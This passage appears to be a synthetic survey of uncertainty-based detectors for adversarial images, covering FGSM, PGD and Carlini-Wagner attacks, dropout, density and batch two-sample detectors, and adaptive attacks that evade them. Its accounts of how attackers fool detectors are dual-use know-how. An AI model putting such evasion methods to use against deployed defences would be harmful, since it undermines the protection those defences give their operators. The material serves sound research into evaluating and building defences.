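# Uncertainty quantification as a defence against adversarial attacks

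## How uncertainty is supposed to reveal an adversarial input

Uncertainty quantification gives each prediction of a machine-learning model a number that estimates how unreliable the prediction is likely to be. In an example from *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023), a doctor uses this number to decide which machine-drawn tumour outlines need a closer look. Researchers have also tried using such numbers to defend against adversarial attacks, in which someone deliberately alters an input to make the model's prediction wrong. If an attacked photograph or database record produces unusually high uncertainty, the system can reject it rather than try to correct the model's answer. New detectors of this kind still appear, such as *USAD* (2026), an uncertainty-aware statistical detector.

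### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible, deliberately chosen change to a test image can alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The same altered images often fooled other networks with different architectures or training data. In the standard illustration, reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, but adding a faint noise pattern makes it label the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The network is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one, which is a problem for a defence that uses uncertainty to detect attacks.

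The size of a change to an image is measured by a distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual choices. If $\delta$ is the difference between the altered and the original image, the $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that differ, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the maximum allowed value of one of these distances. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, the attacker may change every pixel, each by at most $\epsilon$. The panda attack used $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. None of these distances matches human perception exactly, and a budget means little unless the norm and pixel scale are stated.

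Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. Take a single linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the unit's output shifts by $\epsilon m n$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $n$ is 3,072, so with $m = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.007$ the shift is about 2.2, although no pixel has visibly changed. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), applies this reasoning to a whole network:

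$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $L$ the training loss. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel increases the loss, and FGSM moves each pixel one full step in that direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it in this form:

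$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ moves any result outside the budget back inside it. A single step from $x$ with $\alpha = \epsilon$ is FGSM. The Basic Iterative Method (BIM), common in the detection literature, is a close variant of PGD. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence concerns the classifier's loss, whereas a detector adds a second quantity that plain PGD ignores.

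The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the squared size of the change to the input plus a weighted penalty that stays high until the network outputs the attacker's chosen wrong label. The penalty includes a setting, $\kappa$, for how far the wrong class must lead the runner-up. An attacker can raise $\kappa$ to produce a confident mistake instead of a marginal one, and an uncertainty score is likely to miss confident mistakes.

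### What the attacker knows

A detector's success rate means little unless the reader knows what the attacker knew. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of attacker. An unaware attacker (the paper's "zero-knowledge adversary") builds adversarial examples against the classifier alone, without knowing that a detector is present. A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker can train a substitute detector on similar data and attack that, hoping that the resulting examples also fool the original. A fully informed attacker also knows the detector's parameters and can mount an adaptive attack, using a loss function that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together.

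The result for one of the three attackers can determine the result for another. If an unaware attacker evades the detector, there is no need to test better-informed attackers, and if a fully informed attacker fails, a partly informed one will too. A detector tested only against unaware attackers has therefore passed only the easiest of the three tests.

An attacker can have full access to the classifier without knowing about the detector. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) varies the two independently, combining "whitebox" and "blackbox" attacks on the classifier with full or no knowledge of the detection scheme. A result labelled "white-box" may therefore come from an attack that did not target the detector.

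### Where the uncertainty score comes from

A classifier normally ends in a softmax, a function that turns its raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. These serve as class probabilities, and their entropy gives the simplest uncertainty score:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for two classes is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$.

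A single softmax vector cannot distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself, such as a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty arises when the input is unlike anything in the training set, so the data did not determine what the network should answer. An attack detector should measure epistemic uncertainty, which requires several predictions for the same input.

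A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values, and its prediction is an average over that distribution. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so practitioners estimate it by sampling. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the reference method, is in practice limited to models with a few hundred thousand parameters, according to *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024). Monte Carlo dropout takes far less computation. It runs one trained network repeatedly with random units switched off and treats each run as a sample. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) used 50 runs per image, and *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) used 20. Deep ensembles train several networks from different random starting weights. The computation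 required usually limits an ensemble to between five and ten networks, as *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes, and with so few, it can miss whole regions of plausible predictions. Other networks output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities in a single pass.

Randomness in a model's predictions changes how one should attack the model. An FGSM or PGD step computed from a single dropout pass follows the gradient of one random sub-network. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that the attack should first average the predictions, then follow the gradient of the loss computed on that average. An evaluation that omits this step can make a stochastic model look more robust than it is.

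Suppose now that $T$ passes give the probability vectors $p_1, \dots, p_T$, with average $\bar p$. The total uncertainty splits in two:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t) + I$$

The left side is the predictive entropy, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The sum on the right is the expected entropy, which measures how uncertain each pass's prediction is on average and serves as the aleatoric part. The remaining term, $I$, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much the passes disagree and serves as the epistemic part. An example with two classes and two passes shows how these quantities behave (in nats).

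| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.01, 0.99) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

When both passes give even odds, the model treats the input as ambiguous, and the predictive entropy of 0.693 is all aleatoric. When the passes are confident but contradict each other, the predictive entropy is the same, but nearly all of it is mutual information. A detector that thresholds predictive entropy will therefore reject a clean but ambiguous digit along with the suspicious one.

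The bottom row shows how an attack can go undetected. Suppose the true class is the one with probability 0.01, and an attack has pushed both passes to the same wrong answer. Both scores are then as low as they would be for a clean image that the model classifies correctly with the same confidence, so no threshold can distinguish the two images.

Several detectors use the variance of the softmax probabilities across passes instead of mutual information. This works about as well because, as Smith and Gal showed, expanding the logarithm in the formula for mutual information gives the variance as the leading term, up to a constant factor. In the table, the variance is 0.24 per class for the contradictory passes and zero in the other rows, so, like mutual information, it cannot flag an input on which the passes agree.

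Wimmer and colleagues accept the algebra of the decomposition but doubt that its parts measure what their names suggest. A model that regards every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible for the probability of a class, which is the usual way to represent complete ignorance, has a mutual information of only 0.193 nats. A model split evenly between "certainly yes" and "certainly no" has the maximum of 0.693, although it arguably knows more. Wimmer and colleagues also argue that the aleatoric estimate is unreliable whenever epistemic uncertainty is present, since the model computes it from beliefs that may be wrong. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) notes the criticism but still describes the approach as principled and popular, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026)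 uses the same split with the same averages. The objection matters less for detecting attacks, because a detector only has to rank inputs, whatever the parts are called. But mutual information still responds more strongly to confident disagreement than to diffuse ignorance, and an attacked input may not produce confident disagreement.

### Why an attacked input should look uncertain

Natural images fill only a thin region, called the data manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that an adversarial change must push an image off this manifold, since it does not alter what the image shows. The training data contains no examples from there, so a good measure of the model's uncertainty should rise.

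They already saw that detection would depend on where the attacked point lies. If it lies far from the training data of the wrong class, a simple estimate of data density will expose it. If it lies close to both that data and the decision boundary, they hoped Bayesian uncertainty would detect it when density failed. If it lies in a "pocket", near the wrong class's data but well away from the boundary, they expected it to be very hard to detect.

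The hypothesis is that attacked inputs lie away from the data and that the model is uncertain about them there. For ordinary attacks, the evidence for the first part is fairly good. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, shifted, rotated and scaled by known amounts, so that they could compute the nearest genuine image to any attacked one. The nearest genuine image was almost always the original, which means the attack had moved the image away from the data at nearly a right angle. A cruder test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

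The same authors also constructed adversarial examples that stay on the manifold. They changed the code from which a generative model draws the image, rather than the pixels, and obtained misclassified images that look plausible, such as an 8 that has lost its tail. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) tests the hypothesis directly, using data that lie on a sphere by design and an attack that projects every step back onto it. How easy on-manifold attacks are remains unclear. Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain than regular ones, whereas *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports higher attack rates for them. Both studies approximate the manifold for real images, so some of these examples may lie slightly off it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) nevertheless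 concludes from their existence that leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples. A detector that measures distance from the data has little basis for flagging an attacked input that resembles the data.

The claim about the model's uncertainty has even less support. Smith and Gal found some evidence for it by comparing two ways of blending digits. Blends made in the latent space of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images to a short code and reconstructs them) look like real but ambiguous digits, and on these the entropy rose while mutual information stayed roughly flat. Blends made by averaging pixels look like no real digit, and on these mutual information peaked. So mutual information can indicate that an image is unlike the data. But when Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty over the whole latent space, they found "holes" where the dropout network was very confident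 about nonsense images. They attribute these to dropout exploring the neighbourhood of one good setting of the weights and missing the others, which leaves regions that an attack can exploit. A small ensemble of dropout networks closed some of the holes.

An attacker can lower a model's uncertainty score without trying to. In an early study, Goodfellow and colleagues reported that a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM inputs at $\epsilon = 0.25$, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A ten-class prediction at that confidence has an entropy of at most about 0.17 nats, out of a possible 2.30. As Smith and Gal pointed out, any attack that drives the probability of a wrong class towards one also lowers the predictive entropy, and therefore the upper bound on mutual information, which can never exceed that entropy.

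An informed attacker can do it deliberately, and here the defence rests on its weakest premise. The uncertainty score is itself a function of the input, and the attacker controls the input. Anyone able to follow the gradient of the loss can usually follow the gradient of the score as well. Ledda and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\delta} \; U(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p < \epsilon$$

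where $U$ is whichever uncertainty measure the defender has chosen. An attacker who also wants a wrong label adds the classification loss. Carlini and Wagner broke all ten of the early detectors they examined with attacks tailored to each. In *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, attacks designed to evade detection left an ordinary network's entropy distributed exactly as on clean images, and a dropout network's mutual information almost so. The hypothesis describes where careless attacks happen to land. It gives no reason why a careful attacker could not land somewhere else within the same budget.

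According to *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022), defences built on the off-manifold idea have a poor record. The idea persists in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026), which looks for attacked images by the abnormal patterns they leave in a network's internal features, and compares its method with older detectors that measure distance or local geometry in feature space.

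### From score to decision

The system computes the score $s(x)$ and answers only if $s(x) \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is a chosen threshold. Otherwise it abstains and either passes the input to a person or discards it. This is called selective prediction. The defender can set $\tau$ using only clean data. For example, setting it at the 99th percentile of clean scores rejects 1% of legitimate inputs.

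That 1% is the false positive rate, and the share of attacked inputs that the gate catches is the true positive rate. A paper should report both. Ledda and colleagues cite a dropout-variance detector that, with a threshold of 0.02, caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs in ten classes) at a false positive rate of 1%. An adaptive attack later defeated it. Even at the original rates, the gate stops mostly innocent inputs when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, then out of 100,000 inputs the gate stops 96 attacks and about 1,000 innocent inputs.

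AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random attacked input gets a higher score than a random clean one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that attacked inputs tend to get the lower scores. On photographs of cats and dogs attacked with BIM, Smith and Gal measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the mutual information of a dropout network and 0.07 for its predictive entropy. The entropy was usually lower for attacked images because the network was more confident about them than about genuine ones. Feng and colleagues dispute the mutual information result, and trace the earlier evidence for Bayesian robustness to implementation errors.

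A defender could reverse the rule and reject inputs on which the model looks too certain, but would have to know in advance which way the attack moves the uncertainty score. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) tried a version of this on PGD examples, assuming that attacked inputs would show lower uncertainty than clean ones. The paper cautions that this does not provide a mechanism for robustness, because it uses side information that the attack had made the model very confident.

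AUROC values from different papers are comparable only if the test sets are alike. Smith and Gal reported separate figures that exclude failed attacks. Like Feinman and colleagues, they included images with random noise among the harmless inputs, so that a detector that only responds to noise would not be mistaken for one that detects attacks. Some papers treat clean images as the positive class, so their true positives are correctly identified clean images.

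Selective accuracy is the share of answered inputs that the system gets right, so it measures the whole system rather than the detector. Feng and colleagues average it over a range of thresholds. In their set-up the lowest possible value is 12.5%, so a result near that figure means total failure. Selective accuracy should always be reported with coverage, here the share of inputs answered, because a system that answers almost nothing can easily be accurate.

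What gets an uncertainty score depends on the task. In image classification, each image gets one score. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so the model produces a map of scores, commonly the entropy or variance at each pixel, which must be combined to judge the whole image. Uncertainty tends to be high along the edges of objects even without an attack. In tabular data, the input is a record with named fields, and the score belongs to the record's predicted class. Visual similarity can't determine what counts as a small change to a record, so the perturbation budget needs a different justification. In out-of-distribution detection, the score has to separate the kinds of inputs seen in training from inputs that come from elsewhere, such as photographs of clothing given to a model trained on digits. An attacker can either lower the score of an out-of-distribution input until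 the detector accepts it or raise the score of an ordinary input until the detector rejects it.

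## Dropout and density detectors for image classifiers

In 2017, Feinman and colleagues built a detector for attacked images, based on the hypothesis that such images lie off the data manifold. For each image, it measures how much a dropout network's predictions vary from pass to pass and how close the image lies to the training images of the predicted class. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the two measurements into a single probability. The detector works with any classifier trained with dropout, without changing it.

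### What the two features measure

The dropout variance comes from $T = 50$ passes over the same image. With $p_t$ for the probabilities from pass $t$ and $\bar p$ for their average, it is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^\top p_t - \bar p^\top \bar p$$

Suppose two passes over two classes give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). The squared lengths of these vectors are 0.82 and 0.50, which average 0.66. The mean prediction is (0.7, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.58, so $U = 0.66 - 0.58 = 0.08$. Feinman and colleagues average over the classes instead of summing, which gives 0.04 here and does not affect how the detector ranks images.

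The density feature uses the activations $\phi(x)$ of the network's last hidden layer, where the classes should be easier to separate than in raw pixels. If the network assigns the image to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images of that class, the density is

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each training image adds nearly 1 to the sum if its activations are close to those of $x$, and nearly 0 if they are far away. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. If it is too small, the estimate falls to nearly 0 in the gaps between training images, and if it is too large, the estimate smooths out real differences in density.

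The density feature is meant to catch attacked images that lie far from the wrong class's training data. The dropout variance is meant to catch those near both that data and the decision boundary. Neither is likely to catch an image in a "pocket".

Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image with its clean original to check that the features moved as expected. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the variance rose for 92.9% of images and the density fell for 92.4%. With BIM, the result depended on when the attack stopped. If it stopped at the first wrong prediction, the variance rose for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images. If it continued for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary, the variance rose for only 4.0%, but the density still fell for 98.8%, so the detector depended on density for these images. The extra steps made the network's dropout passes agree on the wrong class,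 although the attack was not designed to reduce the variance. Smith and Gal later saw the same effect in predictive entropy.

### Scores against unaware attackers

The table gives the AUROC of the combined detector. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes selected pixels to their minimum or maximum value.

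| Dataset | FGSM | BIM, stopped at the boundary | BIM, continued past it | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The combined detector did better than either feature alone. The lowest score, 0.72, was against FGSM, the simplest of the attacks.

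These scores are probably too favourable. Every attack came from an attacker who did not know about the detector. Feinman and colleagues also trained the logistic regression on examples from the same four attacks they used to test it, although they call the method oblivious to the attack algorithm. Many of the changes to the images were also larger than an attacker needs. Their version of the Carlini-Wagner attack limits the number of changed pixels, not the Euclidean size of the change, and on MNIST it produced an average $L_2$ distortion of 4.71. The $L_2$ version needs about 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network.

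### Carlini and Wagner's re-test

In the same year, Carlini and Wagner tested the two features as separate detectors, using the $L_2$ version of their attack. In every test, the attacker had to produce a specific wrong label, not just any error.

| | Density | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware attacker, MNIST | Detected (no rate given) | 75% detected |
| Unaware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Not detected | 95% detected |
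| Informed attacker | Evades the detector on MNIST (no rate given) | Succeeds 98% of the time |
| Mean $L_2$ distortion, MNIST (2.05 with no detector) | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| Mean $L_2$ distortion, CIFAR-10 | No extra distortion needed | 1.1, about five times the undefended figure |

On CIFAR-10, the density feature failed even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases the attacked image had a higher density than the original, so a detector that rejects low densities would be more likely to reject the original. This contradicts the earlier finding that density fell for 92.4% of Carlini-Wagner examples. The two papers used different networks and attacks of different sizes. The attacks in the original paper had an average $L_2$ distortion of 2.70 on CIFAR-10, compared with roughly 0.2 for the $L_2$ version on an undefended network. Neither paper separates the effects of these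 differences, but the earlier result may have depended on changes much larger than the attack required.

Evading the density detector on MNIST required an adaptive attack. The attacker looked for an image that stayed close to the original, received the chosen wrong label and had a density at least as high as that of the median training image. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then adjusted it until its density was high enough. They estimated the density from only 100 training images. An attacker who had 5% of the training data, none of it used by the defender, succeeded with the same distortion.

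The dropout detector was harder to evade. Carlini and Wagner first had the attack optimise a single function that combined the variance with the classifier's outputs, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. They traced this to a difference in scale between the variance, which is computed from probabilities, and the network's raw outputs, which the attack works on. No single weight balanced the two. They then removed the variance from the function, fixed several random dropout sub-networks, and looked for an image close to the original that all of them would assign to the chosen wrong class. The variance is low when the sub-networks agree, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

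Dropout still resisted attack better than most of the ten schemes in the study. Two schemes that train a network to recognise adversarial examples raised the distortion required on MNIST by only about 10%. A detector attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 network raised it by 34%, and blurring the image did not raise it. Carlini and Wagner call dropout the only defence they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. They also describe dropout's distortion of 3.68 on MNIST as the largest that any of the defences required, although they report 3.81 for density.

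In practice the extra distortion offers limited protection. On MNIST it is almost large enough for people to notice, but on CIFAR-10 even a fivefold increase remains imperceptible. The difficulty for the attacker also seems to have a limit, because fooling every random sub-network is about as hard as making an adversarial example that transfers to a separately trained network, which attackers could already do. The examples made for one dropout network fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time, or 98% of the time if the mean distortion increased to 4.23.

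Ledda and colleagues cite a 96% detection rate for CIFAR-10, but the figure appears to come from this re-test, where it applies to FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner give no separate false positive rates for the 75% and 95% figures in the table.

The re-test did not cover the logistic regression that uses both features. An attacker would have to satisfy both conditions at once, which might require more distortion on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the density feature would probably add little, since it could not detect even the unaware attacker.

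### Replacing density with a second network

In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2020) kept the logistic regression but changed the features. They attacked one image with BIM at increasing perturbation budgets and recorded its uncertainty. The uncertainty was close to its maximum when the predicted class changed, then fell as the network's confidence in the wrong class grew. An uncertainty score is therefore most useful against attacks that barely succeed.

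Their detector computes four measures of uncertainty from 50 dropout passes. The epistemic measure is the class-averaged dropout variance, as before. The aleatoric measure averages $p(1-p)$ over passes and classes. "Scibilic" uncertainty is the epistemic measure divided by the aleatoric one, and the fourth measure is predictive entropy. For the two passes in the earlier example, the epistemic measure is 0.04, the aleatoric measure is 0.17 and their ratio is about 0.24. The ratio should pick out inputs on which the passes disagree for reasons other than ambiguity in the image.

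The fifth feature, the closeness score, replaces kernel density and does not require a bandwidth. Tuna and colleagues recorded the classifier's last-hidden-layer activations for every training image, a copy of it with random noise and a copy attacked with BIM. They trained a small second network to predict the image's true class from these activations. Because it was trained on attacked copies with their correct labels, the second network can often recover the true class when the classifier is wrong. The closeness score is the probability that the second network assigns to the class the classifier predicted. It is high when both networks predict the same class and near zero when an attack fools only the classifier.

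The table shows AUROC under BIM. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale images of clothing, and the budgets are $L_\infty$.

| Dataset | Budget | Epistemic uncertainty | Closeness score | All five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| MNIST | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
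| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the epistemic and closeness scores complemented each other as intended, with the closeness score making up for the drop in the epistemic score at the larger budget. On CIFAR-10, all four uncertainty measures instead did better at the larger budget. The scibilic ratio was the least reliable feature. On Fashion-MNIST at the larger budget, its AUROC was 0.33, so it usually ranked clean and noisy images as more suspicious than attacked ones.

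The abstract reports AUROC scores of up to 99% "regardless of the attack algorithm", but the combined detector reached only 0.72 against FGSM on CIFAR-10, where the closeness score alone was barely above chance. Tuna and colleagues observe that closeness works poorly when attacks often fail, because the two networks then still agree, and this may explain the FGSM result. On the same dataset, the detector reached 0.96 or 0.97 against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Epistemic uncertainty alone reached at least 0.93 against these two attacks. Both look for small changes just sufficient to alter the label, so dropout passes are likely to disagree on the images they produce.

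Tuna and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, but one would probably work. The closeness score comes from a second neural network, and among the ten schemes in the 2017 re-test, those that relied on extra networks were the easiest to defeat. An informed attacker could follow the gradient through both networks to look for an image that both assign to the same wrong class. The second network was also trained on BIM examples, which may partly explain its high scores against BIM and the closely related PGD. Attackers can also use the uncertainty measures themselves. Tuna and colleagues mention that in earlier work they built attacks from a model's epistemic uncertainty.

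### Testing batches of images

Carlini and Wagner had also tested maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of images to see whether they come from the same distribution. It could not distinguish 100 attacked MNIST images from clean ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

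*USAD* applies a two-sample test to batches of images and does not test single images. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images, collects incoming ones into a batch of, say, 50, and tests whether the batch differs from the reference set. If it does, the system can slow down the sender, run a defence that needs more computation or ask a person to look. The paper justifies not testing single images by citing a result that detecting individual adversarial images is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. In return, the defender can set the rate of false alarms in advance.

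MMD mainly compares the centres of the two sets. An attacked batch can have nearly the same centre as clean data and still be more spread out or more tightly packed. The new test therefore compares spread, using the activations of the classifier's next-to-last layer. For a set of images with features $f(x)$, it defines the variance as

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), f(x))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

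where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the set and $\ell$ is a Gaussian similarity that equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The first term is therefore 1, and $V$ is 1 minus the average similarity of two random images. The variance discrepancy is the squared difference between the values of $V$ for the reference set and the batch. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the discrepancy is $(0.3 - 0.5)^2 = 0.04$. Because the difference is squared, the defender does not have to know in advance whether an attack will increase or decrease the spread.

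A second statistic, the perturbation-based covariance discrepancy, is based on how stable each image's features are. The method makes 200 copies of an image, adds slight random noise to each and computes the covariance matrix of their features, which records how far and in which directions the features scatter. It then uses MMD to compare the matrices from the batch with those from the reference set. This resembles dropout variance, but the randomness is in the input rather than the network.

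The test combines the two statistics, written as a vector $s$, into

$$s^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} s$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ describes how they vary together on clean data. This prevents the test from counting the same evidence twice. To set the threshold, the method pools the reference images with the batch, shuffles them into two new groups and recomputes the combined statistic, repeating this 100 times. It flags the batch if the original value exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones. The probability of flagging a clean batch is then at most 5%.

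The main results measure test power, the share of attacked batches that the test flags at this 5% level. Random guessing would score 0.05. The table below is for batches of 50 images, all attacked with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. ImageNet-1K contains photographs in 1,000 classes. The baseline, SAMMD, applies MMD to the classifier's features.

| $L_\infty$ budget | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, new test | ImageNet-1K, baseline | ImageNet-1K, new test |
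|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.160 | 0.298 | 0.107 | 0.748 |
| 2/255 | 0.554 | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.998 |
| 3/255 | 0.871 | 1.000 | 0.765 | 1.000 |
| 4/255 | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 1.000 |

The advantage is largest at the smallest budgets, where attacks are hardest to see. But AutoAttack was the easiest of the five attacks in the ImageNet experiments to detect at a budget of 1/255. At that budget, the new test's power was 0.640 against Carlini-Wagner, 0.217 against PGD, 0.196 against BIM and 0.135 against FGSM. These figures also can't be compared with the earlier detectors' AUROC values, because those detectors had to judge each image separately.

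The evaluation included an adaptive attacker with full access to the classifier and the test. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, the attack increased the classification loss while reducing the detection statistic. For batches of 10 images, the power of the variance discrepancy alone fell from 1.000 to 0.186, and that of the covariance discrepancy fell from 0.486 to 0.388. Under this attack, the combined test had a power of 0.818 with 10 images, 0.998 with 20 and 1.000 with 30 or more.

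That is a better record than the earlier detectors have, but the attack may have been too weak to be conclusive. All the paper's iterative attacks run for five steps, and its adaptive objective subtracts the detection statistic from the classification loss without a weight to balance them. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout failed because the terms in its objective were on different scales, and an attack with a better objective then succeeded 98% of the time. A longer attack with a tuned objective would be a more convincing test of the new method.

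An attacker can also hide a few attacked images among ordinary ones. With PGD at 4/255 and batches of 50, the combined test had a power of 0.900 when 40% of the images were attacked and 0.350 when 20% were. The variance discrepancy alone had a power of 0.778 at 20%, so combining the statistics does not always help. According to the paper's analysis, when the share of attacked images halves, the test needs roughly four times as many effective samples to keep the same error rate, and the effective sample size depends on the reference set as well as the batch. An attacker who needs only one successful image could therefore send it among ordinary traffic with little risk of triggering the test.

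The test checks for any difference in spread or stability, so a flagged batch is not necessarily an attack. For example, a change of camera could trigger the test if it altered the same features, so the reference images must represent what the system normally receives. The defender also needs access to the classifier's internal features. The combined test took 0.13 seconds per batch on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 seconds on ImageNet-1K, while the variance discrepancy alone took about 0.02 seconds on either dataset.

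Video suits the method better because the frames of one video form a natural batch. In a small experiment on 65 videos from two classes of an action-recognition dataset, the test detected 81.5% of successful attacks and raised no false alarms on clean clips. For batches of separate images, the paper shows how to split each statistic into contributions from individual images, so a defender can rank the images in a flagged batch by how suspicious they are. The 5% limit on false alarms applies to the test on the whole batch, not to these rankings.

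## Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes as detectors

The attack that beat dropout in 2017 found images on which all the random sub-networks gave the same wrong answer. Those sub-networks are close variants of one trained network. A full Bayesian neural network would instead average over all the weight settings that fit the training data, including very different ones. Networks that differ this much may be less likely to give the same wrong answer.

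Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which weights are plausible before the model has seen any data. It then reweights each setting $w$ by how well it explains the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The posterior is the probability distribution over a network's weights given the training data. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples weights exactly from the posterior if it runs for long enough. Variational inference needs less computation. It approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions, such as those with an independent Gaussian for each weight. Monte Carlo dropout is a crude form of variational inference.

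### Conditions that rule out adversarial examples

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) proved that a model with two properties cannot have adversarial examples. They count a wrong prediction as an adversarial example only if the model is confident in it, because a system could reject predictions with low confidence. The theorem is therefore about detection rather than accuracy.

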